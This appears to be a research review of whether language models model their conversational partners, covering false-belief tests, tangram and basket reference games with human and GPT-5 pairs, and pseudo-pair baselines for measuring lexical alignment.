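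Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, tried something close to this. Ravens hide food and guard it from thieves. Each bird first learned to look through a peephole into the next room, where it could watch a person hide cheese. Later it hid its own food while a loudspeaker in the empty next room played the sounds of another raven. With the peephole open, nine ravens finished hiding their food faster, and returned to improve their hiding places less often, than when another raven was next door but couldn't see in. They had reacted the same way when another raven could watch them through a window. In the peephole test there was no other raven to see, so they couldn't have been following its gaze.

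Of these animal studies, this one best answers the objection, but it has limits. The researchers found no significant difference between the peephole and window conditions, but with nine birds, this is weak evidence that the ravens treated the two alike. As a group, the ravens also didn't reliably choose places that couldn't be seen through the peephole. *An avian perspective on simulating other minds* (Emery and Clayton, 2016) takes the study to raise the question of whether animals simulate other minds (imagine themselves in the other's place) rather than theorize about them. Dogs failed a related test in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*.

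The same idea would work with tangrams. A vision-language model could first play as the matcher on a blue-framed screen that shows every figure mirrored. It would then direct someone else whose screen also has a blue frame. If it swapped left and right for her from the first description, it couldn't have learned to do so from her behaviour.

There may also be something between reading minds and reading behaviour. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed in 2009 that people have two ways of tracking beliefs. One is flexible but slow and demanding. The other is fast and doesn't represent beliefs as such. It records where someone last came across an object and predicts that she will act as if the object were still there. This is enough to pass the classic false-belief task, since Jill last came across her toy in the drawer. It might also be enough to explain the great apes that looked in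 the right place in a 2016 false-belief test, which *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (Bugnyar, 2017) describes.

The fast way can track where someone last found a thing, but it fails when how she sees the thing matters. A director with only this ability could record which names Mia has met and which cards they led to, and that would be enough for most of a reference game. But it couldn't represent that Mia sees a waiter where everyone else sees a skater, which is the kind of difference tangrams bring out.

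According to *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello concluded in 2008 that chimpanzees have a theory of mind if the term is taken broadly, but probably not if it means understanding false beliefs. A language model could likewise have a useful model of its partner without being able to track everything its partner believes.

### Why question-and-answer tests were hard to interpret

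In most early tests of language models, researchers gave the model a short story and asked what a character believed, so the model had no partner to interact with. Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. He concluded that either the models had acquired theory of mind or the tests had never measured it. Tomer Ullman rejected that choice. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) summarizes his view as being that a test can be valid and still leave room for doubt about a machine that passes it.

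One reason for doubt is that models may have seen the answers. The classic stories appear in many papers and textbooks, so they are probably in the training data. Hu and colleagues also warn of "training away": when researchers find a question that a commercial model gets wrong, the company can train the model on it. The model then does better on the next test, even if it has only memorised another answer. Writing new questions doesn't fully solve this, because models behind a company's interface may learn from those too. Hu and colleagues recommend using openly available models that nobody updates after the test appears.

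A model can also be right for an unrelated reason. If Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model may answer that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because that is where forks usually are.

To rule out such shortcuts, Ullman made small changes to familiar stories. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Models correctly answered that she would expect chocolate, but they gave the same answer when the bag was transparent and Sam could see the popcorn. This looked like proof that they had matched a pattern without following what Sam knew.

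But failures are also hard to interpret. People do worse on the altered stories too, though not as badly as the models did. Hu and colleagues point out that such a story tests whether the reader can reason about Sam, but also whether the reader knows what transparency implies and can keep it in mind. The wording may also mislead: in another story, a label "confusingly" gives the wrong contents, and that word alone may lead a reader to expect someone to be confused.

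Models trained to reason at length before they answer do better, but not on everything. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, January 2026) uses new stories based on Ullman's changes, written so that models couldn't have seen them in training. It reports scores on 14 questions, each worth up to one point. Anthropic's Claude got 10 points with reasoning on and 7 with it off. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, which all reason before answering, scored between 9 and 9.5.

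About three quarters of the lost points came from two stories. In one, Adu puts a flower on top of a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu comes back, he should see it as soon as he walks in. Every model answered that he would look on the chest, and Claude's summary of its own reasoning described the story as a classic false-belief task. In the other story, a transparent bag and an aquarium should have made the flower just as easy to see, but only GPT-5 got any credit. De Haan and colleagues suspect that these stories are hard unless one pictures the room. The statement that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away might also mislead people as well as models. Without human scores on the same questions, it is hard to tell how much the failures count against the models. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, so the failures may also be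 out of date.

Older results that de Haan and colleagues reprint suggest a related weakness. On a reworded false-belief benchmark, OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, answered 100% of the questions correctly when the character had a false belief, but only 36% when the belief was true. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, scored 38.5% on false beliefs and 80.5% on true ones. The reasoning model had the better average (68% against 59.5%), but it seems to have usually answered as if the character's belief were false. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new kind of theory of mind.

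### Why researchers turned to interaction

Even a perfect score on such questions wouldn't show that a model uses what it knows about people when it interacts with them. Researchers usually assume that people do, since someone who can predict that Jill will look in the drawer can normally act on that prediction. Riemer and colleagues argue that a language model may make the prediction without acting on it, so a test has to let the model act. Most of the benchmarks in Sarıtaş and colleagues' review instead make the model an onlooker. Riemer and colleagues recommend cooperative games such as Taboo and Codenames, in which a player has to choose clues that a particular partner will understand.

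Interaction has two other advantages. First, a new partner's reactions can't be in the training data, and no lookup table could cover all the ways a game might go. Second, a model acting as director in a reference game has to consider its partner without being asked what the partner thinks. Hu and colleagues note that language models often need a prompt before they show anything like theory of mind, whereas people tend to think about minds unprompted.

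Even in live interaction, a model can score well without modelling its partner. Researchers have published tangrams and people's names for them since the 1980s, so a model may produce "the ice skater" from memory. If its partners are all much alike, a director can also do well with a fixed policy or by copying. Riemer and colleagues therefore judge a task by how much a player would lose by treating one partner as if she were another. A director that plays only with Mia, or with people who understand the same descriptions, would lose nothing, so a good score can't show that it has a model of her.

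## Do people and language models become more efficient together?

In the two most complete experiments on this question, both from 2026, pairs of people became more accurate and more concise as they repeated the task. Pairs of a person and a language model improved a little in one experiment and got worse in the other. Two copies of the same model reached near-perfect accuracy in one and declined in the other. Some of these failures have little to do with partner modelling. A director that loses its place in a list, or a matcher that can't recognise the figures, will lower a pair's score however well it models its partner.

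### Models that could follow short messages but didn't write them

Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, tested the two roles separately and without live human partners. They used 54 recorded games between people. Each game had four similar photographs and six rounds. A model playing the matcher received a human director's recorded messages one at a time, along with its own earlier choices and the correct answers. The messages got shorter over the game because the director had adapted to the original human matcher, and the model's mistakes did not change them.

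GPT-4 could use earlier rounds to work out what a shortened message meant. With the history, it found 88.9% of the photographs in round 1 and 91.2% in round 6, although the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. When the researchers showed it each message without the history, its accuracy fell from 87.5% in round 1 to 83.8% in round 6, presumably because the later messages contained less information. In round 6, the history therefore raised accuracy by about seven percentage points.

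The models did worse as directors. Hua and Artzi had GPT-4 play the matcher and told the directors nothing about length. GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus wrote longer messages in later rounds. Two open models, IDEFICS and LLaVA, mostly repeated their first message for each photograph. Because these two were open, the researchers could measure how probable each model rated a given text. They made a second version of every human game, in which the director repeated the first-round messages to the end. Both models gave the repetitive version a higher probability than the real one in all 54 games. This was a general bias toward repetition, which would have shown up with any partner.

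The stronger models shortened their messages only after explicit instructions. All five models are long out of date, but later work also finds a gap between understanding a partner's short messages and writing short ones.

### Twelve baskets and four kinds of pair

In their basket game, Zeng and colleagues had people and GPT-5.2 play both roles, in every combination. The people were recruited online and knew that their partner might be an AI system, but not whether it was. The researchers turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning so that it would answer at conversational speed.

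The published version by Zeng and colleagues covers 89 pairs. The table's last four columns give the average change from one round to the next, and brackets mark changes the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. "All words" counts everything both players wrote in a round, while "description words" counts only the content words the director used to describe the baskets.

| Director, matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy (points) | All words | Turns | Description words |
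|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, human | 32 | 80% | +4.0 | −74.9 | −4.1 | −36.6 |
| AI, AI | 18 | 92% | −5.3 | (+10.6) | (−0.3) | (−1.8) |
| Human, AI | 22 | Lowest of the four | (−1.1) | (−129.1) | −5.7 | −32.0 |
| AI, human | 17 | 85% | −15.3 | (−24.7) | (+0.2) | −37.3 |

Human pairs behaved much as the Stanford students had in 1986. By round 4 they matched over 90% of the baskets, using fewer words and turns. More than half of the content words in a description had appeared in the previous round's description of the same basket. One pair came to call a basket the "scary rodent", a name the matcher had helped create.

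The AI pairs were more accurate than people at first, but their accuracy fell from 92% to 77% by round 4. They wrote about 1,350 words in the first round, roughly three times as many as human pairs, and their word count was about the same in the last round. Their lexical overlap stayed at around 60% because they kept using long descriptions that changed little. In round 4, one director was still describing the same picnic basket by its shape, its lid, the direction the lid opened and the strap in the middle.

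When a person directed and GPT-5.2 matched, accuracy was poor throughout, and the pairs needed more words and turns than any others. The model kept asking for confirmation. The directors' descriptions weren't the main reason for the extra length, since they were only about 100 words longer per round than those given to human matchers, and they got shorter as the game went on. One director adapted to the model's wording, but the model didn't settle on hers. She described a basket as a front-facing rabbit with red eyes, and the model asked twice whether it had little feet. She then added the feet to her description, but when she later dropped the eyes, the model brought them up again.

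Accuracy fell most steeply when GPT-5.2 directed and a person matched, dropping by about 46 points between rounds 1 and 4 on a linear fit. These pairs' descriptions still got shorter at almost exactly the same average rate as those of human pairs, although most of the reduction came in round 2. Anyone who looked only at description length would have concluded that the model was adapting to its partner about as well as a person does.

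The transcripts show some of what went wrong. One matcher spent two rounds working out which of two similar bucket-shaped baskets the model meant, and chose correctly both times. In round 3, when the same basket was the target, the model described one shaped like a cat's head. In round 4, it described a basket that the matcher had already placed. When she pointed this out, the model told her the placement was correct. Some matchers seem to have given up asking questions. People who had matched for the model rated how far the collaboration had improved at an average of 2.1 out of 5, compared with 4.9 among those who had matched for another person.

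These mistakes also affect the overlap score, which fell by about 0.1 per round in these pairs. If a director describes the cat's head instead of the bucket, its description will share few words with its earlier description of the bucket, even if it has never changed its name for either. Zeng and colleagues attribute the fall to needless new wording, which probably explains some of it.

### Fifty turns with GPT-5

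In the tangram game that Jones and colleagues used, the screen marked one target at a time, which made it much harder for a director to lose its place. They ran the experiment in October 2025 with GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting. GPT-5 got the same instructions as the 109 students who took part, plus directions for formatting its answers. Nobody told the students whether their partner was human.

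The results below are from the first of their two experiments. Each block contains ten tangrams, and overlap is the Jaccard index.

| Pair | Accuracy, first to last block | Words per description | Lexical overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human–human | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| AI–AI | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | Highest throughout, about twice the human figure by the end |
| Human–AI | 54% to about 70% | In between, about 30 at the end | 0.23 to 0.30 |

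All three kinds of pair improved on all three measures by more than chance would explain, but the AI pairs cut only two words out of 58, which is trivial. Their accuracy rose quickly, to 86% in the second block and 99% by the fourth. Their overlap by the end implies that they were repeating descriptions almost word for word.

Mixed pairs and AI pairs began at nearly the same low accuracy. The AI pairs overcame this initial difficulty in one block, but the mixed pairs mostly didn't. Jones and colleagues argue that the low start also counts against the idea that the AI pairs succeeded simply because two copies of GPT-5 already describe tangrams alike, since they should then have understood each other at once. The pairs needed to see what worked. But the copying director in the earlier example could also learn from seeing what worked, without a model of its partner.

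The descriptions suggest why copying helped mixed pairs less. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, labeled 68% of descriptions in human pairs as using only an analogy, such as "the ice skater", compared with 5% in AI pairs. Most of the other descriptions in AI pairs gave the arrangement of triangles and squares, either alone or with an analogy. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that the model didn't adopt. People also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to each other, which suggests they noticed a difference and tried to adjust for it.

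Jones and colleagues then looked for a more direct sign of adaptation. A director who pays attention to her partner should stay closer to a description that worked than to one that failed. They compared successive descriptions of the same tangram and found this pattern in human pairs, in AI pairs, and when a person directed for GPT-5, but not when GPT-5 directed for a person.

This is the experiment's most interesting result for partner modelling because it concerns how the director responds to the matcher, regardless of message length. But it is tentative, because the researchers hadn't planned the analysis, and a clear effect in three groups with no clear effect in the fourth doesn't prove that the fourth differs from the others. The players also swapped roles, so the last successful description of a figure may have been the human's. To reuse it, GPT-5 would have had to adopt a phrase like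 "the ice skater" instead of its own description in terms of triangles, whereas with a copy of itself it could repeat text in its usual style. In the second experiment, which used a different prompt, GPT-5's descriptions did stay more similar after a success, so the model was capable of the pattern.

Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to see the figures in compatible ways before they can agree on names for them. Two copies of GPT-5 do because they share their training, but a person and GPT-5 may not. Their second experiment partly supports this, since mixed pairs remained less accurate than human pairs even when the model wrote messages as short as a person's.

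If shared training is what matters, two different models should also have trouble with each other. Zeng and colleagues tested this in a small follow-up with the baskets. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro started at 92% or 83%, depending on which model directed, and ended at 50% in both cases. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 started at 25% or 33%, then rose to 62.5% with one arrangement of roles and fell to 8% with the other. No combination did as well as two copies of GPT-5.2. But each combination played at most two games, and a game has only 12 baskets, so one mistake lowers that game's score by more than eight percentage points. A first-round score of 25% could also mean that one of the models had trouble with the images or the required answer format.

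### Why AI pairs improved in one study and declined in the other

Members of both teams later worked together to investigate the disagreement. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model, either GPT-5.2 or the newer GPT-5.5, play 40 games with the baskets. Some directors got a general request to be concise but informative, as in the original basket study. Others got forceful instructions to use only a word or two in later rounds, like those in Jones and colleagues' second experiment. The forceful instructions cut the number of words by 63% for GPT-5.2 and 76% for GPT-5.5, so the researchers concluded that the two studies had disagreed because of their prompts.

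That explains the difference in length between the basket study and the second tangram experiment, but not the difference in accuracy. In the first tangram experiment, descriptions hardly got shorter. Without a forceful instruction, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both kept writing long descriptions, so the two studies have consistent results on length. It remains unexplained why GPT-5 pairs became more accurate while GPT-5.2 pairs became less accurate.

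The joint paper also contains good evidence on accuracy, because the researchers repaired the basket software before they began. Accuracy was high for both models and both prompts. The researchers noted a drop for GPT-5.2 with the forceful prompt, but its accuracy was still 92.5% in the fifth round. In the original study, accuracy for GPT-5.2 pairs had fallen to 77% by the fourth round.

Fixed roles are an unlikely cause of the decline, because the same player directed throughout in the joint study, as in the original one, and accuracy still held up. Swapping roles may still have helped the GPT-5 pairs, for example by letting each copy reuse the other's descriptions, but nobody has directly compared fixed and swapped roles.

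The timing of feedback also seems less important than it first appears. Jones and colleagues' players learned the result after each choice, and the basket players after each round. But each picture came up only once per round or block, so both groups could learn whether a description had worked before they needed it again. Immediate feedback could still speed up improvement by teaching a director something general about its partner during the first block, such as that geometric terms don't help. But it isn't necessary to prevent a decline, since the pairs in the joint study avoided one without it.

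Reasoning may have made some difference. GPT-5 used a little of it, while GPT-5.2 in the main basket experiment used none. In a follow-up, Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 pairs more. These are the accuracies in the four rounds:

| Reasoning setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (main experiment) | 92% | 90% | 84% | 77% |
| Low | 100% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| Medium | 92% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
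| High | 92% | 92% | 83% | 100% |

Zeng and colleagues emphasise that accuracy didn't rise steadily at any setting, and take this as a sign that the pairs lacked common ground. However, a pair that starts at 92% or 100% has almost no room to improve. None of the three settings ended near 77%, which is at least as relevant. As with the mixed models, there were at most two games per setting, so this only hints that reasoning helps a model keep track of its place. Reasoning didn't make the pairs brief, since at the high setting they used 1,981 words in the first round and 1,809 in the last.

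The most likely cause of the decline is the difficulty of keeping track of which basket to describe next. The software marked the target in the tangram game, but in the basket game the director had to read the order from a picture of 12 baskets and remember how far it had got, while conversations about three other orders built up in its input. The original software placed the picture of the current baskets near the beginning of that input, before the conversation. Zeng and colleagues noticed that directors sometimes described baskets in the wrong order in later rounds.

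The repaired software put the current picture just before the model's next message and kept each earlier round's results next to the conversation they belonged to. It also reminded the matcher which positions were still empty. A change to the prompt's wording may also have mattered. The original prompt told both models that feedback from earlier rounds showed "DIFFERENT baskets", although the same 12 came back each time in a new order. A model that took this literally had good reason not to reuse its established names. The new prompt said that the baskets were the same and that useful names should carry over. The researchers made these repairs together, so their results don't show which one mattered most.

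Losing track of where the pair was in the task might help explain why GPT-5.2 did so much worse with human matchers than with a copy of itself. AI matchers tended to repeat the whole description and give the position, as in "into slot 9", which left a running record of the pair's progress. People typed "done" or "got it", which is efficient between people but gives a model less text to keep its place by. Nobody has tested this, but if it is right, part of the model's poor performance with human partners came from their short replies rather than from a failure to understand them.

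Finally, the pairs began at different levels. The tangram matchers couldn't ask questions and had to choose among figures that all looked roughly like people, so even two copies of GPT-5 started at 56%. The basket pairs could talk until they were satisfied and started at 92%. The same ability to learn from experience would therefore produce a large gain for the tangram pairs and almost none for the basket pairs.

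### When the model can't recognise the figures

Knowing that its partner calls a tangram an ice skater won't help a matcher that can't see the resemblance. In *TRACE*, Bingham (2026) measured how well models recognize tangrams from descriptions, without any interaction. Six models designed to match images with text received 991 descriptions that human directors had written in the first round of recorded games, and chose among 12 tangrams. They were right between 15% and 39% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. People had found about 77% of the figures from a first message alone.

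These models are much simpler than GPT-5, so their scores don't apply to it. But the scores show that a system can fail at a reference game before it has a partner. Bingham also gave the models more context by adding to each description that it referred to a black tangram silhouette, and this made one widely used family of them less accurate.

The worst result for AI pairs comes from *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game* (Zhao and Conwell, 2025). Pairs drawn from five models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, played six rounds. Their accuracy stayed between 10% and 30%, although they had the full conversation and regular reports of their accuracy. Human pairs in existing recordings had improved from 78% to 96%. Zhao and Conwell were puzzled that the directors' first descriptions seemed largely accurate.

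If the descriptions were good, the matchers probably couldn't connect them to the images. A director in such a pair rarely sees a description succeed, so it has no basis for an agreement with the matcher and no reason to say less. The experiment shows that these models couldn't play the game well, but it provides little evidence about whether they could model a partner.

The way a game presents its pictures can also hide or mimic adaptation. In their main setup, Hua and Artzi showed the four photographs again in a new order at every turn, which added up to 96 images by the end. IDEFICS got worse until it was only guessing. When the photographs appeared once and kept the same labels, every model improved over the rounds, and GPT-4 and Claude reached 100%. This improvement may not show learning about a partner because, as Hua and Artzi point out, fixed labels let a matcher learn that "the blue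 one" goes with image B and answer correctly without looking at the image again.

Some researchers check how well a model perceives images before they interpret its conversation. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) excluded a Llama model that could read only 19% of the labels on the tangrams. They used GPT-5 instead, and the GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 95% of rounds without reducing their effort.

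How a pair's accuracy changes over the rounds gives a rough idea of what is wrong. Zhao and Conwell's pairs scored close to chance from the start, which suggests a problem with vision. GPT-5.2 pairs with the baskets began at 92% accuracy, so they could evidently see and describe them, and their decline has to come from something that built up over the rounds. Neither pattern is good evidence about whether a model understands its partner.

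Three findings from the mixed pairs are harder to attribute to vision or bookkeeping. GPT-5.2 kept asking for confirmation of baskets it had already matched. GPT-5 often didn't adopt the short names people offered, and its descriptions for people showed no clear tendency to stay the same after a success. The prompt partly explains the first finding, because it told the director to encourage confirmation and gave the matcher sample phrases for expressing doubt. When Zeng and colleagues removed the detailed rules, an AI pair still used about 1,000 words a round, though this again rests on one or two games. The other two findings are consistent with a director that has the history in its input but doesn't use it to adapt to the particular person. They could also come from a strong tendency to describe things in its own way, which a different prompt might weaken.

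### Newer models

Zeng, Paige and colleagues had tested GPT-5.5, the newest model in any of these games, by June 2026. With the general request to be concise, its pairs averaged 710 words per round, compared with 1,251 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5 was less wordy from the start, but it still shortened its descriptions only modestly from round to round, keeping full descriptions and routine confirmations even when earlier rounds had gone well.

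GPT-5.5 played only with copies of itself. The researchers warn that two copies may agree on a name more easily than two different models or two people would, and that a short description given early could confuse a partner who sees the object differently. So a model that does well with a copy of itself might still do badly with a person, as GPT-5 did.

No published study seems to have replicated these results with human partners on any model released since mid-2026. The results for mixed pairs cover only GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 under particular prompts. Better vision and better tracking of long inputs could make mixed pairs considerably more accurate without changing how a model treats its partner, so a new study would need to count wrongly described targets separately from descriptions that the partner misunderstood.

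## Is a language model's wording specific to its partner?

In the tangram experiment by Jones and colleagues, pairs of GPT-5 copies repeated each other's wording far more than pairs of people did. Each copy may have adapted to the other, but because the two copies have the same weights, they might also have chosen the same words without exchanging any messages.

Copies of a model can match each other without any shared history. According to *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), two copies tend to pick the same obvious option in games that reward players for making the same choice. This similarity can hurt them in games where they need to choose differently. To tell what a pair's history adds, researchers need to know how much wording two players would share if they had never met.

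### Comparing partners with strangers

Healey, Purver and Howes (2014), in *Divergence in Dialogue*, made this comparison for everyday conversation. They kept one person's remarks in order and replaced the other person's replies with remarks picked at random from the rest of the recordings. A good deal of overlap remained. In one example, someone remarks that a vehicle looks good. On a scale from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (exact repetition), the real partner's reply scores 0.14, while a stranger's comment that something "was so good grilled" scores 0.20. After controlling for repeated words, the researchers found that people reused the sentence structure of the remark they were answering slightly less than chance would predict.

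Randomly chosen remarks are a crude baseline, because people talk differently at the beginning and end of a task. Duran, Paxton and Fusaroli (2019), in *ALIGN*, recommend taking two people who each did the same task with a different partner and interleaving their turns in the original order. Bernieri and colleagues built similar "pseudointeractions" in 1988. Duran and colleagues say that researchers don't agree on which baseline is best.

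In *Analysing Cross-Speaker Convergence in Face-to-Face Dialogue*, Ghaleb, Rasenberg and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to a repeated reference game in which 66 Dutch-speaking pairs described 16 unfamiliar objects over six rounds. On average, 34% of utterances in real pairs contained wording that both partners used for the object, compared with 14% in pseudo-pairs. The share rose from 27% to 37% over the rounds in real pairs but didn't rise in pseudo-pairs. So people use some of the same words because they are describing the same objects, but they share many more words with a partner they have talked to.

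### How to build a pseudo-pair

Wang and colleagues applied this control to language models. Their human data come from an existing collection of 42 English-speaking pairs. Each pair saw a board of 20 coloured tangram pieces, and the matcher clicked on the one the director described. A correct choice earned a point and the players swapped roles, while a wrong one lost two points and the round continued.

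For the AI version, 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies played the game. The researchers used the August 2025 version of the model, since replaced by newer ones, at its high reasoning setting. GPT-5 can't click, so the matcher chose each piece by giving the software its two-letter label. The players weren't allowed to mention the labels to each other, and the software ended a session as soon as one did. The researchers didn't ask the models or the people to be brief.

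To build a pseudo-pair, the researchers took a round from one real pair and looked for a similar round from another. Both rounds had to have the same target and occur at nearly the same point in their sessions, never more than two rounds apart. They also had to involve a similar number of turns and have the same outcome, although the researchers relaxed these two conditions when nothing else was available. Among the candidates, they chose the round with the lowest mismatch score. Under their strictest settings, and leaving out a term that is the same for every candidate, the score is

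mismatch = 1.5 × difference in round number + difference in total turns + difference in director's turns + difference in matcher's turns

Suppose pair A found a crown-shaped piece in round 7, with one turn from each player. Pair B had the same target in round 6, with two turns each, and in round 8, with one turn each. Round 6 scores 1.5 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 5.5 and round 8 scores 1.5, so round 8 is the better match because its score is lower. Players from A and B have both talked about the crown, but never with each other. Any wording they share has to come from the piece, the task or what the players had learned before the game, which for two copies of GPT-5 includes all their training.

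The researchers then listed the informative words and phrases that both players in a pair had used, grouping near-equivalents such as "the angular piece" and "angular shape". A turn counted as shared if it contained at least one item from the pair's list.

### What the comparison found

| | GPT-5, real | GPT-5, pseudo | Human, real | Human, pseudo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 45 | 20 | 42 | 21 |
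| Rounds | 905 | 238 | 3,288 | 204 |
| Rounds per pair | 20.1 | 11.9 | 78.3 | 9.7 |
| Shared expressions per pair, before grouping | 114 | 41 | 17 | 0.7 |

Among people, roughly one turn in five contained shared wording when the partners were real, and very few did when they weren't. The odds ratio was 6.85. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. A 20% chance means odds of 0.25. Dividing those by 6.85 gives odds of about 0.036, which is a chance of about 3.5%.

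For GPT-5, the average share of turns with shared wording was 0.979 in real pairs and 0.982 in pseudo-pairs. The odds ratio was 1.26, with a 95% interval from 0.99 to 1.61. That interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the researchers couldn't distinguish real pairs from pseudo-pairs. They conclude that GPT-5 pairs coordinate without forming conceptual pacts.

GPT-5 also barely shortened the descriptions its partner had to read. When a piece became the target for the second time, human directors cut their descriptions from 29 words to 15 on average (47%), while GPT-5 went from 72 to 69 (about 4%). Near the end of a session, people used about 30% as many content words per round as at the start, and GPT-5 used about 90% as many.

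The number of turns is less informative. Human pairs went from about five turns per correct choice to about two, while GPT-5 pairs averaged 2.03 from the beginning and stayed at about two. But the instructions required the AI matcher to announce that it knew the answer and explain why before choosing, so a successful round took at least two turns and GPT-5 pairs had almost no room to improve.

GPT-5 pairs usually succeeded, but less often in later rounds. The odds of failure tripled with each standard deviation increase in round number. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the pairs not building on their shared history, which they should draw on most in late rounds.

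The counts suggest another explanation. There were 45 failed rounds, and all 45 sessions ended when a player leaked a label. A wrong choice didn't end a round, because the matcher could try again. Each session's one failed round was therefore probably its last. Failed rounds averaged 6.6 turns, so the players seem to have been in difficulty before the leak. If this is right, rule-breaking under difficulty became more common, which is poor evidence about how well the partners understood each other.

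### Could the test have missed a difference?

GPT-5's turns averaged about 59 words, compared with about 7 for people. Nearly any 59-word description of a crown-shaped piece will contain something from the pair's list. The measure records only whether a turn contains any shared wording, so it would give the maximum score both to real partners with 30 words in common per description and to strangers with 15. Even an odds ratio as large as the human one would have raised GPT-5's share of turns with shared wording only from 98.2% to 99.7%. The interval rules out an effect that large on this measure, but GPT-5 could still have adapted how much of its partner's wording it used, or which words it picked up.

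The lists give slight evidence of such a difference. Real GPT-5 pairs shared about 5.7 expressions per round, and pseudo-pairs shared about 3.4. But real sessions were also longer, which gives two players more chances to use the same expression, so length alone might explain the gap.

Length also complicates the human result. Human pseudo-pairs lasted about 10 rounds and real pairs 78, so the pseudo-pairs' lists had much less time to grow. Human pseudo-pairs also only had to match on the outline of the target, which could differ in colour or size, while GPT-5 pseudo-pairs matched on the exact piece. Both differences would exaggerate the contrast between people and GPT-5. The 21 human pseudo-pairs had only 14 shared expressions in total, so the odds ratio of 6.85 is probably a rougher estimate than its narrow published interval (6.51 to 7.20) implies. The effect is hard to doubt, since Ghaleb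 and colleagues also found one, though their percentages correspond to a smaller odds ratio of about 3.2.

Wang and colleagues also used a measure that is less prone to hitting a ceiling. They divided the number of times shared wording occurred in each round by the number in the pair's own busiest round. Real GPT-5 pairs peaked between rounds 7 and 10, and pseudo-pairs followed a similar but lower curve, with a modest gap in the middle rounds. The researchers accept that history may add a little to what GPT-5 brings from training. The gap was much larger in people. Reuse continued past round 80 in real pairs but collapsed by round 15 in pseudo-pairs. Here too, the shorter pseudo-pairs make the curves hard to compare.

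Because sessions ended at the first leaked label, a GPT-5 pair had each piece as its target only 1.72 times on average, compared with 3.93 for people. A pact that needs three or four mentions to settle would seldom have had time to form. Wang and colleagues reply that people already shorten their descriptions by the second mention, while GPT-5 barely does. That is a good answer about length, but it leaves open whether GPT-5's wording would have become more specific to its partner later on.

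All the GPT-5 pairs also worked through the same sequence of 80 pictures, taken from one human session, though they started at different points. The researchers could therefore match pseudo-pairs on the exact piece, but players who had never played together also had nearly identical things to describe. The researchers recommend repeating the test with pictures from other sessions and with human-model pairs, which they didn't include.

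In their most important reply, they agree that the lack of any penalty for using more words probably explains why GPT-5's descriptions stayed long, but argue that it can't explain why the wording wasn't specific to the partner. A director can be wordy and still prefer the words her partner has used, in which case long descriptions should be more alike within real pairs than across them. The argument is sound, but it depends on a measure that can detect this difference in long descriptions, and their main one probably can't.

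### Giving copies something to adapt to

A perfectly matched pseudo-pair of GPT-5 copies differs from a real pair only in having no shared history. The two copies still have the same training, and if both would call a piece a "three-pronged crown" anyway, neither learns anything from the other's wording.

Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, avoided this problem. They gave 17 copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, different instructions about how to write, then had every pair of copies discuss what makes a day a good day. They checked whether grammatical structures that a copy used in the second half of a conversation had appeared in its partner's first half, and compared the result with the first halves of unrelated conversations.

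The copies matched their own partner more often than they matched a stranger. The effect size was 0.198 (an odds ratio of about 1.22), compared with 0.228 (about 1.26) in recorded phone calls between people. GPT-5's tangram descriptions also had an odds ratio of about 1.26, though that result was inconclusive. The measures are too different to compare directly, but an odds ratio of 1.26 can evidently reflect real adaptation, as in the phone calls.

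So GPT-4o does adjust to its partner, at least in grammar and when the two start out different. Kandra and colleagues suggest that it does this by continuing from the conversation so far, much as priming works in people, but with a far greater memory for the exact text. They don't believe that it keeps an explicit model of its partner. A director that only copied earlier phrases would pass their test. More overlap in real pairs than in pseudo-pairs would therefore show that history shapes a model's wording, but not that the model has connected this history with a particular partner.

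### Does this fit the accuracy gains of GPT-5 pairs?

In tests by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 pairs started with low accuracy and ended near 100%, so shared training alone wasn't enough for success. The researchers say the pairs built "genuine context-driven conventions", but the pairs could have learned from their history without developing wording of their own.

Suppose every GPT-5 director describes a certain figure as a large triangle above a tilted square, and every GPT-5 matcher at first picks the wrong figure. Feedback shows the matcher which figure the description refers to, so it chooses correctly next time. The pair has improved because of its history, since players can share all their words from the start and still need experience to connect them with the right picture. But the matcher could use what it learned with any other copy of GPT-5.

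On this reading, the two experiments are consistent. Wang and colleagues let their matchers ask questions and guess again, which the earlier study did not. These matchers succeeded in 96% of the first 20 rounds, so their accuracy could hardly improve with experience.

Jones and colleagues could check this with their existing data by comparing each description with a different pair's description of the same figure in the previous block. A high score on this pseudo-pair baseline would mean GPT-5 pairs mostly arrive at the same descriptions independently.

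### What a finer measure would need

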